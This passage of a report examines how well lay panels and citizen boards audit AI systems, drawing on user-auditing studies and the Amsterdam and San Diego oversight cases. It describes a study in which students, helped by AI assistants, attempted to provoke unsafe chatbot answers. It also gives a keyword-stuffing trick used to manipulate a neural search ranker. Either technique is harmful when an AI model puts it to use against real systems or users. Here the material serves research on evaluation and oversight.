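The method can only build an auditor's predicted opinions out of other people's. If the original raters included hardly anyone with the auditor's background, even the closest match may be a poor one. The predictions could therefore be least accurate for the people whose views the filter's developer had neglected. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, found that a form of collaborative filtering based on neural networks was of limited use for predicting individuals' toxicity ratings. IndieLabel uses a different form, so the finding may not apply to it. Its developers showed that 20 ratings were enough to train the model, and auditors can add more to improve it. Auditors also read the real comments before reporting them, so a bad prediction is more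 likely to waste their time than to create a false example. It could still distort the chart and any claim based on it about how common a problem is.

*A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that 17 people without technical training used an auditing tool to test a filter that scores comments for toxicity. They independently found the same sorts of problems as earlier expert audits, such as higher toxicity scores for comments that mentioned racial or gender identities. They also reported that the filter missed veiled hate and penalised slurs reclaimed by the groups they once insulted, problems that had received less attention.

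This is some of the best evidence that lay people can add to expert findings, because finding these faults requires knowing how particular communities speak. But the experts had worked earlier and without IndieLabel, and might have found the same faults if they had used it. Some experts may also have known about the problems described as "underreported."

### Making lay findings useful to developers

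A good report can be useless if nobody at the company can act on it. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) draws on interviews with 12 people in the industry who had tried to involve users in looking for unfair behaviour by algorithms. Nine did so as part of their main job. The other three had started on their own initiative, partly so they could use users' reports to persuade colleagues of the need for fairness.

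WeAudit, a platform for checking AI image generators, is meant to produce reports that developers can use. Its designers worked with lay users and industry practitioners. Park and colleagues describe its workflow as two overlapping loops, Investigate and Deliberate, with six activities: explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify. A user might ask for pictures of a nurse, inspect the results for a pattern, consider whom the pattern could harm, and write a report. Other users can then discuss the report and check whether they get similar pictures. Worked examples and other people's searches help users who do not know where to begin.

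In a three-week study, WeAudit's users found subtle failures that might otherwise have been missed. Practitioners who read their reports found them actionable and were interested in adding them to their regular evaluations. This is encouraging, but interest doesn't commit a company to act, and the number of problems it later fixed would be a better test. The study also evaluated WeAudit as a whole, so its results can't separate the effects of individual features, such as the worked examples and the discussions. Four of the researchers who built WeAudit also co-authored Park and colleagues' paper, so this favourable summary is not independent.

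### Dividing the work between people and AI

In a September 2026 study, Park and colleagues adapted WeAudit's workflow and added AI assistants. One assistant suggested messages that might make a chatbot misbehave, another read the conversation and flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report. People chose which messages to send, decided whether the chatbot had failed, and approved the report.

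The researchers tested the system with 71 students in one course at an American university. The students tried to make a shopping chatbot give unsafe, biased, invented or otherwise faulty answers. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with the assistants. About half worked alone first, which reduces the risk that practice explains the results.

| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
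|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts in total | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attempts that students rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

Together, the students worked for about 14 hours under each condition. They had one success for every 77 minutes of unaided work and one for every 17 minutes with the assistants. Thirty students had a higher success rate with the assistants, six had a lower one, and 35 found nothing under either condition.

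Students also tried more types of tactic with help, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. But the class as a whole had already tried every type without help, so the assistants spread known tactics to more students without adding new types. Some students found the suggestions restrictive, and one said that after using a few, their own messages began to follow a similar style. If every member of a panel used the same assistant, the panel might lose some of the variety that is the main reason for having a panel.

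The assistants more strongly influenced how students judged the results. The second assistant flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts, and the student's label for the type of failure matched the assistant's in 96% of those cases. Students submitted 150 of the third assistant's 160 draft reports without edits. One student said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

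The high rate of matching labels does not necessarily mean that students deferred to the assistant on everything. They counted only 51 attempts as successes, so they must have rejected at least 224 of the 275 flagged ones. But the records would then list a type of failure for many conversations in which the student did not think the attack had worked. Counting those labels would make the chatbot look far worse than the students' own verdicts do.

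No independent expert checked the conversations, so it is unclear how much of the rise in success came from better attacks. Students who saw a warning beside an answer may have become more willing to call it a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing whether the student had help. Some participants were studying computer science or AI, so the group was not typical of lay reviewers, though most had never tried to attack a chatbot.

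The researchers later interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI for online shopping. The practitioners wanted to know what the auditors had tested as well as what had failed, and to repeat a successful attack after a repair. They also wanted to check the AI assistants, and a panel that uses such assistants would need someone to check them too.

### What search users noticed and overlooked

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026), a study from Glasgow, includes the clearest example of lay reviewers missing something. In November and December 2025, 21 participants, many of them students or university staff, examined a Wikipedia search engine that the researchers had built. The study held three workshops of two and a half hours each.

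The search engine had two ways of ranking results. The simpler one, BM25, matched the words in the query. The other, MonoT5, used a neural network to reorder BM25's first 100 results by meaning. For the query "famous doctor", BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of how well a ranking puts relevant results at the top. One of the researchers judged by hand which results were relevant.

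Participants also thought that MonoT5 gave more suitable results, but they noticed that its list of famous doctors was very narrow, which its perfect relevance score did not reflect. One wrote, "All dead? All men?" and added that most of the people listed were European. Others asked what the system counted as fame.

Experts could have found this problem. The Wikipedia articles came from a research competition that scores search engines on how fairly they display articles about different groups, so experts already had ways of measuring it. The workshops also began with a search for "chemist" that drew attention to a lack of gender and ethnic diversity, which prepared participants well to notice the same thing about doctors. The study had no group of experts, so its suggestion that expert audits would have missed such harms is plausible but untested.

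Participants went on to discuss misinformation, political polarisation, the power of a few large companies and the lack of any way to report a bad result. Rezk and colleagues sorted these concerns into a list of harms. Some were about the system the participants were reviewing, and others were about search engines in general. An operator should treat the two differently, because it can add a complaints button but cannot check a single ranking for "political polarisation".

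In the last task, the researchers planted a fault by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography that normally came 17th for the query "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. This exploited a known weakness in MonoT5 and raised the biography into the top five, the only results shown. Participants at first accepted the list as genuine and became suspicious only after the workshop leaders had asked them several times to look more closely.

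Rezk and colleagues attribute this to trust. MonoT5 had performed well earlier, so participants stopped checking it, even though they had come to the workshop to check it. Participants' comments support this explanation. One said people take what AI gives them "as truth". In the preceding task, the screen had labelled MonoT5 "AI-Powered Ranking" and BM25 "Generic Keyword Search", which may have encouraged this trust.

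But every group did the tasks in the same order, so nobody saw the planted result without first seeing MonoT5 do well. Other explanations are possible. Tylenol is an American brand, and some people in Glasgow may not have known what results to expect. Participants may also have been tired, or still looking for bias when the problem was now manipulation. Showing the planted result first to half the groups would have tested the role of trust. Even without that experiment, organisers should give a panel its hardest cases early and include a few known errors to see whether members are still checking.

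### Judging how much a fault matters

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) focused almost entirely on lay people's judgement. They recruited 110 people through Prolific, the research website that Kallina and colleagues also used, and wrote short descriptions of 13 AI systems for government and public services. Each participant assessed up to three systems, rating how risky a mistake would be, choosing which groups it might harm and saying which group designers should focus on most. Participants had no system to test, so the study cannot show whether they would have detected a fault.

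The researchers had given each system a severity score from 1 to 5, based on how vulnerable the affected people were and how much harm a mistake could do. Participants' risk ratings tended to rise with severity, but only by an average of 0.14 points for each additional point, so the gap between the least and most severe systems was about half a point on a five-point scale. The averages for six of the systems show how weakly the ratings tracked severity.

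| System | Researchers' severity score | Participants' average risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting immigration fraud | 5 | 4.34 |
| Allocating housing funds | 5 | 3.86 |
| Monitoring urban air quality | 4 | 3.61 |
| Monitoring students' performance | 2 | 3.22 |
| Managing renewable energy | 2 | 3.13 |
| Evaluating teaching materials | 1 | 4.00 |

Researchers considered the system for evaluating teaching materials the least serious, while participants rated it riskier than the one for allocating housing funds. The researchers' scores were also opinions, and someone who imagines every school in a region adopting a bad textbook could reasonably consider the stakes high. Agreement with the researchers shows that participants did not answer at random, but it does not measure whether they were right.

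Participants were better at identifying some affected groups than others. In 81.5% of responses, they chose at least one group that the researchers had listed for that system, but on average they chose about half of the listed groups. When race or national origin was on the researchers' list, participants chose it at least 86% of the time, compared with 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for parental status. A panel that relies on its members' first thoughts may therefore overlook older people or parents. A checklist would help, though it would also steer members towards the groups its author had thought of.

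Jackson and colleagues also report that people who saw a risk to a group did not always want designers to prioritise that group. For example, participants named veterans relatively more often as potentially harmed than as a design priority, and did the reverse for people of low socioeconomic status. The evidence for this gap is weak. The researchers measured it with standardised residuals, which show how far the answers depart from what one would expect if the two questions produced the same mix of groups. Statisticians usually look for values beyond about 2 in either direction, and the largest reported here is 1.52. The gap also need not reflect any difficulty in turning awareness into action, because someone who thinks a system could harm four groups but has to name the most important one will leave out three.

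Other answers suggest that some participants had trouble with the questions. Ninety per cent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider them, so at least 39% agreed with both. Participants had also watched a video about bias, passed a short test on it and read a fictional social worker's sample answers, all of which may have encouraged them to think about disadvantaged groups.

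Experts do not necessarily agree on priorities either. Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners. One started with the most common type of failure, another put severity before frequency, and a third would have forwarded privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. These choices followed from the practitioners' responsibilities, and more testing would not have settled them.

Lay auditors can also agree about what a system does but disagree about whether it is a fault. Some IndieLabel users objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was aimed at someone as an insult, while others wanted the filter to remove it everywhere. Averaging the two views would produce a rule that neither side supports. Stanford HAI quotes Michelle Lam, who led the project, as saying that it is important to "tease out these differences".

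Organisers can reduce the confusion by asking separately what a system does and how bad that is. A specialist should check whether the benefits tool gives shift workers higher scores, even if all fifteen panel members are certain that it does. The panel should report the range of its members' opinions on how bad that would be, and their reasons. AI companies that consult the public on how a model should behave are mostly asking for value judgements like this one.

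### No comparison against a known list of faults

None of these studies had lay and expert reviewers examine the same system under the same conditions and then compared their findings with a list of known faults. That would be the most direct way to find out what each group misses.

| Study | What counted as a fault | Comparison with experts |
|---|---|---|
| DeVos and colleagues | Whatever participants reported as potentially harmful | None |
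| Lam and colleagues | Disagreement between the participant and the filter | Separate, earlier expert audits |
| Jackson and colleagues | No faults to find, only descriptions to judge | The researchers' own severity scores |
| Rezk and colleagues | One planted result, plus participants' concerns | Standard relevance scores |
| Park and colleagues | Whatever the student judged to be a failure | None |

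IndieLabel comes closest to comparing lay reviewers with experts, because expert audits had already identified some of the filter's problems. The planted result in Glasgow is the only fault on the list that the researchers knew for certain was there, and one fault is too few to estimate how often lay reviewers find faults.

A better experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could plant twelve faults in a copy of the benefits tool, say four in the letters and forms, four statistical, and four that arise only in unusual cases. Residents, professional auditors and a mixed group would each get four days and the same access. Judges would then count the planted faults listed in each report, without knowing which group wrote it.

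They would also have to count false alarms. A group that filed ten reports and found eight of the twelve faults would be more useful to a small office than one that filed ninety and found nine, because the office would have to check and reject dozens more reports to learn of one more fault. None of the studies above reports a reliable rate of false alarms.

The experiment would still favour the experts in one respect, because researchers can only plant faults they have thought of, and lay reviewers' main advantage is supposed to be noticing what nobody had thought of. The judges should therefore also investigate every unexpected report and count those that prove real.

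### Faults that lay review is badly placed to find

Even perceptive reviewers will struggle to detect small statistical disparities from individual cases. For example, the benefits tool wrongly flagged 9% of foreign nationals and 5.6% of other applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, a reviewer would need about 900 faultless applications from each group, far more than any panel will read.

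The discovery of Twitter's cropping bias is consistent with this, because users could run as many experiments as they liked and see each result. Applicants for housing support each receive one decision and cannot see what it would have been if they had a different nationality. If the office gave its panel a test version of the tool, members could submit pairs of invented applications that differed in only one answer. They could then find some disparities that they would never find by reading real files, though they could still miss a small average effect.

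Panels are also likely to miss rare but severe failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. If fifteen panel members had 100 conversations each, they would have only a 14% chance of seeing this even once. With a million users having one conversation a day, it would happen about 100 times daily. If the panel saw no failures in its 1,500 conversations, it could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 500. Adding a few members would barely improve the panel's chance of catching such failures.

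Some failures appear only when a skilled person tries to cause them. Park and colleagues' students knew they were supposed to attack the chatbot, but they judged that 237 of their 248 unaided attempts had failed. They had only 12 minutes and mostly sent single messages, whereas a determined attacker could spend days building up a conversation. A panel's failure to break a system is therefore weak evidence that the system is secure.

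Other faults are not visible to the people they affect. If a recruitment system never shows a vacancy to people over 50, they do not know to complain. An applicant whom the benefits tool wrongly clears has no reason to report the mistake. Finding such faults requires records of everyone the system assessed or left out, and usually the legal power to obtain them.

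## Have residents' panels changed what governments do with AI?

Amsterdam and San Diego have each asked a standing panel to review systems that score or watch residents, and each city eventually stopped using a system that its panel had opposed. But Amsterdam tested its system on real benefit applicants a year after its panel advised stopping, and San Diego's council let the police use its system for about three years against the panel's advice. By the time each city stopped, it had other strong reasons to. Amsterdam's panel did win some smaller changes much sooner.

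### Slimme Check in Amsterdam

When someone applies for social assistance in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and sends it to investigators if it seems doubtful. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or, in some cases, visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payment may be delayed while they investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, cites a city official's figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

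In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm called Slimme Check (Smart Check), which would eventually replace the caseworker's first sorting. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The version they later piloted gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more faulty applications, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

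The Participatieraad, or participation council, was a body of up to 15 citizens and interest-group representatives that advised the city on work and income, whether or not the city had asked. Some members received benefits themselves. According to openresearch.amsterdam, where the city describes the project, the development team gave the panel a detailed presentation at the end of 2021 and answered its questions. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member and campaigner for women on welfare, told the journalists.

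In March 2022 the Participatieraad advised the city to stop. It argued that treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the project disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city could fairly reply that Slimme Check also looked for serious errors and that caseworkers already read every application. Whether the remaining benefit justified scoring every applicant was a question of values.

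Expert reviewers reached the opposite conclusion. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte each approved the project.

The developers followed some of the panel's advice, reducing the number of variables and removing some that could introduce bias, including age. But they carried on with the project, and the panel stopped taking part two months before the first test results arrived.

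### Bias in the tests and the pilot

The city defined fairness as people from different groups facing a similar risk of being wrongly flagged for investigation. It tested its caseworkers by the same measure, which governments rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The results changed at each stage.

| Who or what chose the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals; women |
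| First model, May 2022 | People without Dutch nationality; men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Dutch and non-Dutch nationals equally likely |
| Corrected model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals; women; applicants with children |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The developers corrected the model by reweighting the training data so that faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and those from people with Western nationalities counted for more. The journalists confirmed that this removed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in tests. In the city's own tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

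Neither improvement carried over to the pilot. Between April and August 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while staff reviewed the same ones. Slimme Check was supposed to flag fewer people but flagged more, and it was no better than a caseworker at picking out applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed and now resembled the caseworkers' bias. The journalists discovered the bias against applicants with children, which the city had not tested for.

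The city gives a more favourable account, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on performance. The journalists obtained several versions of the model and the data through a public records request, and had less reason than the city to present the model favourably. On bias, both accounts could be right, because a small pilot can show a gap between groups without enough data to rule out chance. Amsterdam had fewer than 1,600 applications in total, while reliably detecting the gap in the invented benefits office would take about 1,800 faultless ones.

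### Why Amsterdam stopped

Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, saw the plan for Slimme Check in February 2023, after advising the city informally on its AI systems for almost two years. He objected that equalising errors by nationality would not necessarily protect migrant women, and that correcting for this might still leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. In early November 2023 he urged the city to end the project. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

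Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The project team had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but could not rule out that it discriminated. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The council endorsed his decision on 17 April 2024.

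On openresearch.amsterdam, the city says citizen participation played a crucial role in the development phase. This is fair about the design, since the journalists also trace the removal of variables to the panel. The evidence that the panel ended the project is much weaker. The city carried on for 20 months after the panel's letter, then stopped within weeks of de Zwart's recommendation and after a disappointing pilot. The developers had known since the first tests that bias they could not correct would end the project. Dutch politicians also had in mind a recent scandal, involving a risk-scoring algorithm, in which the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud. The government had resigned over it in 2021.

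The panel may have had an indirect influence, because councillors later raised the same concerns. But the city didn't inform the council about Slimme Check until March 2023, a year after the panel's letter. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, complained that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. If the city had been required to send the panel's advice to the council, councillors could have debated the project a year earlier and might have saved part of the roughly €535,000 it cost.

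The failed pilot is also weaker support for the panel's judgement than it seems. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the panel would ever have accepted Slimme Check, because the members felt so strongly about the benefits system. If they would have rejected any risk score, the fact that they were right about this one is only weak evidence of good judgement. De Koning had an interest in defending his project, but the members' own account of their distrust gives his point some support. But their argument about proportionality would have been just as good if the model had worked.

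Ending Slimme Check did not make the treatment of applicants fair, because the work went back to caseworkers whose choices the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the panel had always said so. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times. The city discontinued the Participatieraad as of 2024, so the panel cannot press for the report.

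### What the register entry leaves out

Before the pilot, the city added Slimme Check to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The register's entry, titled *Researchworthiness* (an automatic translation of the Dutch for "worth investigating"), describes the tool's purpose, the kinds of data it used and the staff who checked its results. It marks the tool as out of use and links to a data protection impact assessment. It mentions 15 data points but describes them only in general terms, such as "information about assets". It gives much less information about the project's history.

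| Subject | Register entry | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's advice | Not mentioned | Participatieraad advised stopping in March 2022 |
| Fairness | Treats groups more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics | Pilot wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often |
| Accuracy | Better than a staff member | No better than caseworkers, according to the journalists |
| Reason for ending | Not mentioned | City could not rule out discrimination |

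The claims about fairness and accuracy may have been a reasonable summary of the tests that preceded the pilot. But the city last changed the entry on 10 September 2025, three months after the investigation appeared, and left those claims in place. It also left in a promise to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better. A resident who reads the entry today could reasonably conclude that the city dropped a fairer and more accurate system for no particular reason. An official considering a similar tool in another city would miss the most useful information about this one.

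### San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board

San Diego gave its panel a formal role in approving technology after a dispute over streetlights. About a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which its Sustainability Department promoted as a source of data on traffic and parking. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) recounts that the police took well over a year to realise that some 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. (PANA, which works with immigrants and refugees, campaigned against the cameras, but the article is a reprint from the *San Diego Union-Tribune*.) Officers began using the footage in 2018. Residents protested about privacy, and the whole system was off by late summer 2020.

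In January 2020, a council committee rejected a draft policy on the streetlights' data and asked for rules covering surveillance technology in general. The City of San Diego records that the TRUST SD Coalition, an alliance of civil rights, immigrant and privacy groups that includes PANA, presented its own draft law that July. The council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022. Campaigners therefore helped shape the rules for review as well as taking part in the review itself.

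The Privacy Advisory Board is made up of volunteers, but it is only partly a lay panel. The city reserves some seats for professionals, and members have expertise in law, cybersecurity and other fields, as the board's chair, Tim Blood, explained in Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight*. That makes it more like the FDA's advisory committees than a panel chosen by lottery.

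The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) sets out the procedure for a new technology.

1. The department that wants it holds at least one public meeting in each council district where it would use the technology.
2. The department sends the board an impact report on the technology's risks and a policy on how staff may use it.
3. The board recommends approval, recommends approval with changes, objects, or makes no recommendation.
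4. The council may approve the technology only if its benefits outweigh its costs, it will safeguard civil rights, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.
5. The department then reports every year on how it has used the technology, and the council decides whether it may continue.

Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) describes the law as requiring approval from both the council and the board, but the board can only recommend. The effects of delay also differ. If the board takes no action for 90 days, the department can go to the council without it. If the council has not approved an existing technology within four meetings of first considering it, the city must stop using it.

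### A backlog of 300 technologies

The ordinance initially gave departments one year to put everything they already used through this procedure. By July 2023 they had identified about 300 technologies, and none had completed the procedure, according to Government Technology. San Diego has nine council districts, so 300 citywide technologies would need 2,700 public meetings if each meeting dealt with only one. The council extended the deadline to September 2026, StateScoop reports. It also excluded software used only for the city's internal administration, such as systems for tracking job applicants.

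The ordinance made the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board spend time on small differences between devices. The board's list of documents for its 2023 meetings includes separate use policies for nine drones made by DJI. One policy for all drones, with a note on any model with unusual capabilities, would have left the volunteers more time for systems that cover the whole city.

In January 2024 the council narrowed the law again, this time exempting police databases and security cameras, the local public broadcaster KPBS reported in *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024). EFF, a digital rights group, called the cuts a "stunning reversal". Volunteers were only partly responsible for the slow progress. Six months later, KPBS (2024) reported that departments had identified hundreds of technologies but few departments had sent any to the board,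 which also had vacancies.

On 30 April 2026 the board dealt with the police department's annual reports on 54 technologies at one special meeting. A three-hour meeting would have allowed little more than three minutes for each. Unless members had done most of the work beforehand, they cannot have examined many of the reports closely.

At that point city staff still expected the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board to finish reviewing about two dozen more technologies by September, as they had told it earlier in the month (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2026). By 9 July, staff expected only to start the review by September, according to the board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). Twenty-four technologies in about 11 departments were waiting, and the departments had not finished the paperwork. The board decided to review the technologies department by department, beginning with the city attorney's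 office, because this was the most efficient order. The guide it had issued in March called for ranking existing technologies by their potential impact.

The deadline was 9 September, but a notice to members, *Privacy Advisory Board* (Blood, 2026), cancelled the August meeting and gave 10 September as the next regular date. Unless the board held a special meeting in between, the city missed the deadline for these 24 technologies, even after a three-year extension. Exemptions, which removed technologies from the list without review, may also explain much of the fall from about 300 to 24. In February, a member of the public had reminded the board that the city had already had one extension and warned that residents might not accept another (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2026).

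### Software the board never saw

The board can review only what the city sends it. In December 2025 the police acquired Flock Nova, software that combines investigative data from licence-plate readers, emergency calls and other sources. Axios reported that the city had not told the board, the council or the public. The police reasoned that the software did not need another review because it analysed data from technology the council had already approved.

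This reasoning leaves out what happens when records are combined. A plate reader can place a car on a street at 2 a.m., and an emergency call can place a quarrel in a house on that street ten minutes later. Together the two records may suggest who was visiting whom, which neither could do alone. The board's guide gives this combining of small pieces of personal information as a reason to control how departments share data.

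The city attorney told the board in April 2026 that the agreement was only a trial and that Flock Nova was not a surveillance technology for the board to review. The police say they are not using it and do not plan to feed it data from the plate readers. Blood did not dispute the exemption but asked for board members to take part in close decisions, pointing out that volunteers cannot know what the city is buying. It is also unclear who made this decision, which is another case of Bovens's problem of many hands. Axios reports that the city attorney's office directs the police on how to interpret the ordinance, while the office says it gives advice and does not make the final decision.

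### The vote on licence-plate readers

The board's main dispute with the police was over the plate readers themselves. These cameras use software to record the plate, make, colour and distinguishing marks of every passing vehicle in a searchable database. San Diego mounted about 500 on streetlights, with software from Flock Safety. The police kept the data for 30 days, or longer if they needed it for an investigation.

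The board opposed the readers three times, and each time the council initially did something else.

| Board's advice | Council's response |
|---|---|
| 2023: reject the purchase | 2023: approved the readers, 6–3 |
| November 2025: cease use until the police correct their annual report | December 2025: let the police continue |
| April 2026: reject continued use until the police fully address the board's recommendations | June 2026: continued the contract; November 2026: ended it, 7–0 |

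OB Rag's *San Diego’s Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023) reports the first piece of advice, which was that the city should not buy the streetlights for its police department. OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025) reports the council's 2023 vote.

The advice of November 2025 was more complicated than the table suggests. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2025) record that the board unanimously told the council that Flock and the police were not complying with the ordinance, and that use should stop until the police had corrected their annual report. At the same meeting, the board recommended approving the police department's revised policy on using the readers if the police made certain changes. Together, the recommendations show that the board wanted a pause followed by a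 restart under better controls, but a councillor who wanted to keep the readers could also cite the second one in support. A month later, the council approved policies for all 54 police technologies, as Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025) reports.

The board was blunter at its special meeting in April, when it voted unanimously to separate the plate readers from the other 53 police technologies, accept those 53 and reject the readers, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026). In nearly 40 comments, members of the public opposed surveillance or warned of its dangers, and several urged the board not to act as a rubber stamp. One speaker cited a news report of 14 cases in which police had used plate readers to stalk people they were romantically interested in. The council still voted in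 June to continue the contract.

The readers lost support in the autumn. In September the local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union sued the city and its police over them. Councillor Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the readers, changed sides in October because residents feared that immigration authorities would use the data. A council committee then voted 4–0 to stop using them. PANA's *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026) quotes another former supporter, Kent Lee, who cited residents' fears and the need to save money. Five of the nine councillors were now likely to vote against the readers, a majority but one short of the six needed to override a veto by the mayor, who wanted to keep them.

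On 12 November news broke that the police had allegedly used the readers in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. Councillor Raul Campillo withdrew his support, which supplied the sixth vote. The mayor then promised not to use his veto, saying that Flock and the city's use of the technology had lost the public's trust. The council president moved the yearly review of surveillance technology from December to 16 November, according to PANA's reprint of a KPBS report, *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026).

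That night all seven councillors present voted to end the contract. They also voted 5–2 to withdraw authorisation for the smart streetlights, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). By noon the next day every police officer had lost access to the system, apart from two administrators who were closing it down. The supplier is to remove the cameras at no cost.

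### How much did the board contribute?

The board's advice probably did not change the council's mind. Councillors had declined to follow it in 2023, December 2025 and June 2026. The members who changed sides mentioned immigration enforcement, public money and police misconduct. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) also links the changes of position to the timing of the alleged misuse.

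Opposition to Flock was also growing across the country. Balc (2026), in *After Flock Safety backlash, San Diego could become largest city*, reports that this opposition had influenced the midterm elections and led other cities to drop the company, and that the Los Angeles police had announced in July that they would stop working with Flock. San Diego might well have done the same without a privacy board, since it had switched off its first streetlight cameras in 2020, when it had neither a board nor an ordinance. Residents took about two years to stop the police from using those cameras and about three to stop the plate readers.

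The ordinance did make the final decision easier. It required the council to vote every year on whether the police could keep the readers, so opponents who lost one year knew they would get another vote. When the scandal broke, the council's president only had to change the date of an existing agenda item. The board had also said publicly a year earlier that the police were not complying with the law. This made it harder for the police to present the misuse as an isolated lapse, though there is no direct evidence that it swayed any councillor.

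In one respect the council went further than the board had asked, because it ended the programme altogether. The board wanted the police to stop only until they had met its recommendations, and a subcommittee was still working with them on this in July. Police Chief Scott Wahl objected that the readers had helped in more than 900 cases, including kidnappings and murders. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the cases the police would have solved anyway, but some of the help was presumably real. The police might have kept that help under the board's conditional advice if they had acted on the recommendations sooner.

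### Oakland and the West Midlands

Oakland, also in California, has had a Privacy Advisory Commission since 2016. Members resigned from it in 2025, and San Diego's board lost a member in March 2026. People leave volunteer posts for many reasons, so resignations are weak evidence that a city ignores its advisers. But vacancies leave fewer people to share the reading and may make it harder to assemble a quorum.

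Public bodies may fail to act on advice even when it comes from experts instead of residents. West Midlands Police, in England, has a data ethics committee of experts that advises on its use of data and AI. Marion Oswald, who chairs the committee, led a 2024 study of it based on 26 interviews. Interviews are a good way to learn how people inside an organisation regard a committee's influence, which minutes seldom record. They cannot establish what the force would have done without the committee, and some interviewees may have been kinder about the committee because its chair led the study.

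### Why officials followed some advice and resisted the rest

The advice that Amsterdam accepted promptly was easy to follow. A developer can remove age from a model in a few days, and the project can continue. Following a recommendation to stop would have meant abandoning more than two years of work in Amsterdam, and in San Diego the police would have lost a tool they valued. Officials may therefore adopt a panel's technical suggestions and cite them as proof of participation while rejecting its main conclusion.

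Advice usually has more effect before an operator has committed itself, but both panels were overruled despite advising early. San Diego's board, for example, opposed the plate readers before the city bought them. A review can also come too early to examine some important details. Hofer (2023), in *San Diego’s Privacy Advisory Board Needs a Re-Set*, notes that the ordinance barred the police from soliciting a contract until the board had reviewed the proposal. When members asked to see the contract, the police could truthfully say there was none. Hofer, who chaired Oakland's commission at the time, blames the police for not suggesting changes while the ordinance was still a draft. A second, shorter review of the final contract would let a board check terms such as who owns the data and which other agencies can search it.

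Control of the agenda matters most for systems that officials would rather not discuss. San Diego's board had no chance to object to Flock Nova because other people had decided it did not count as surveillance. A simple remedy would be for departments to send the board a one-page notice of every exemption they claim, with the reason, before they sign a contract. In April 2026 the board asked for early notice of possible contracts, partly because one member expected AI systems that would significantly affect surveillance. Amsterdam's Participatieraad could raise any subject, but the city did not have to take it up. Van der Vliet and other advocates could not get the city to concentrate on what they saw as the real problems, such as the rising cost of living and the endless documents claimants must supply.

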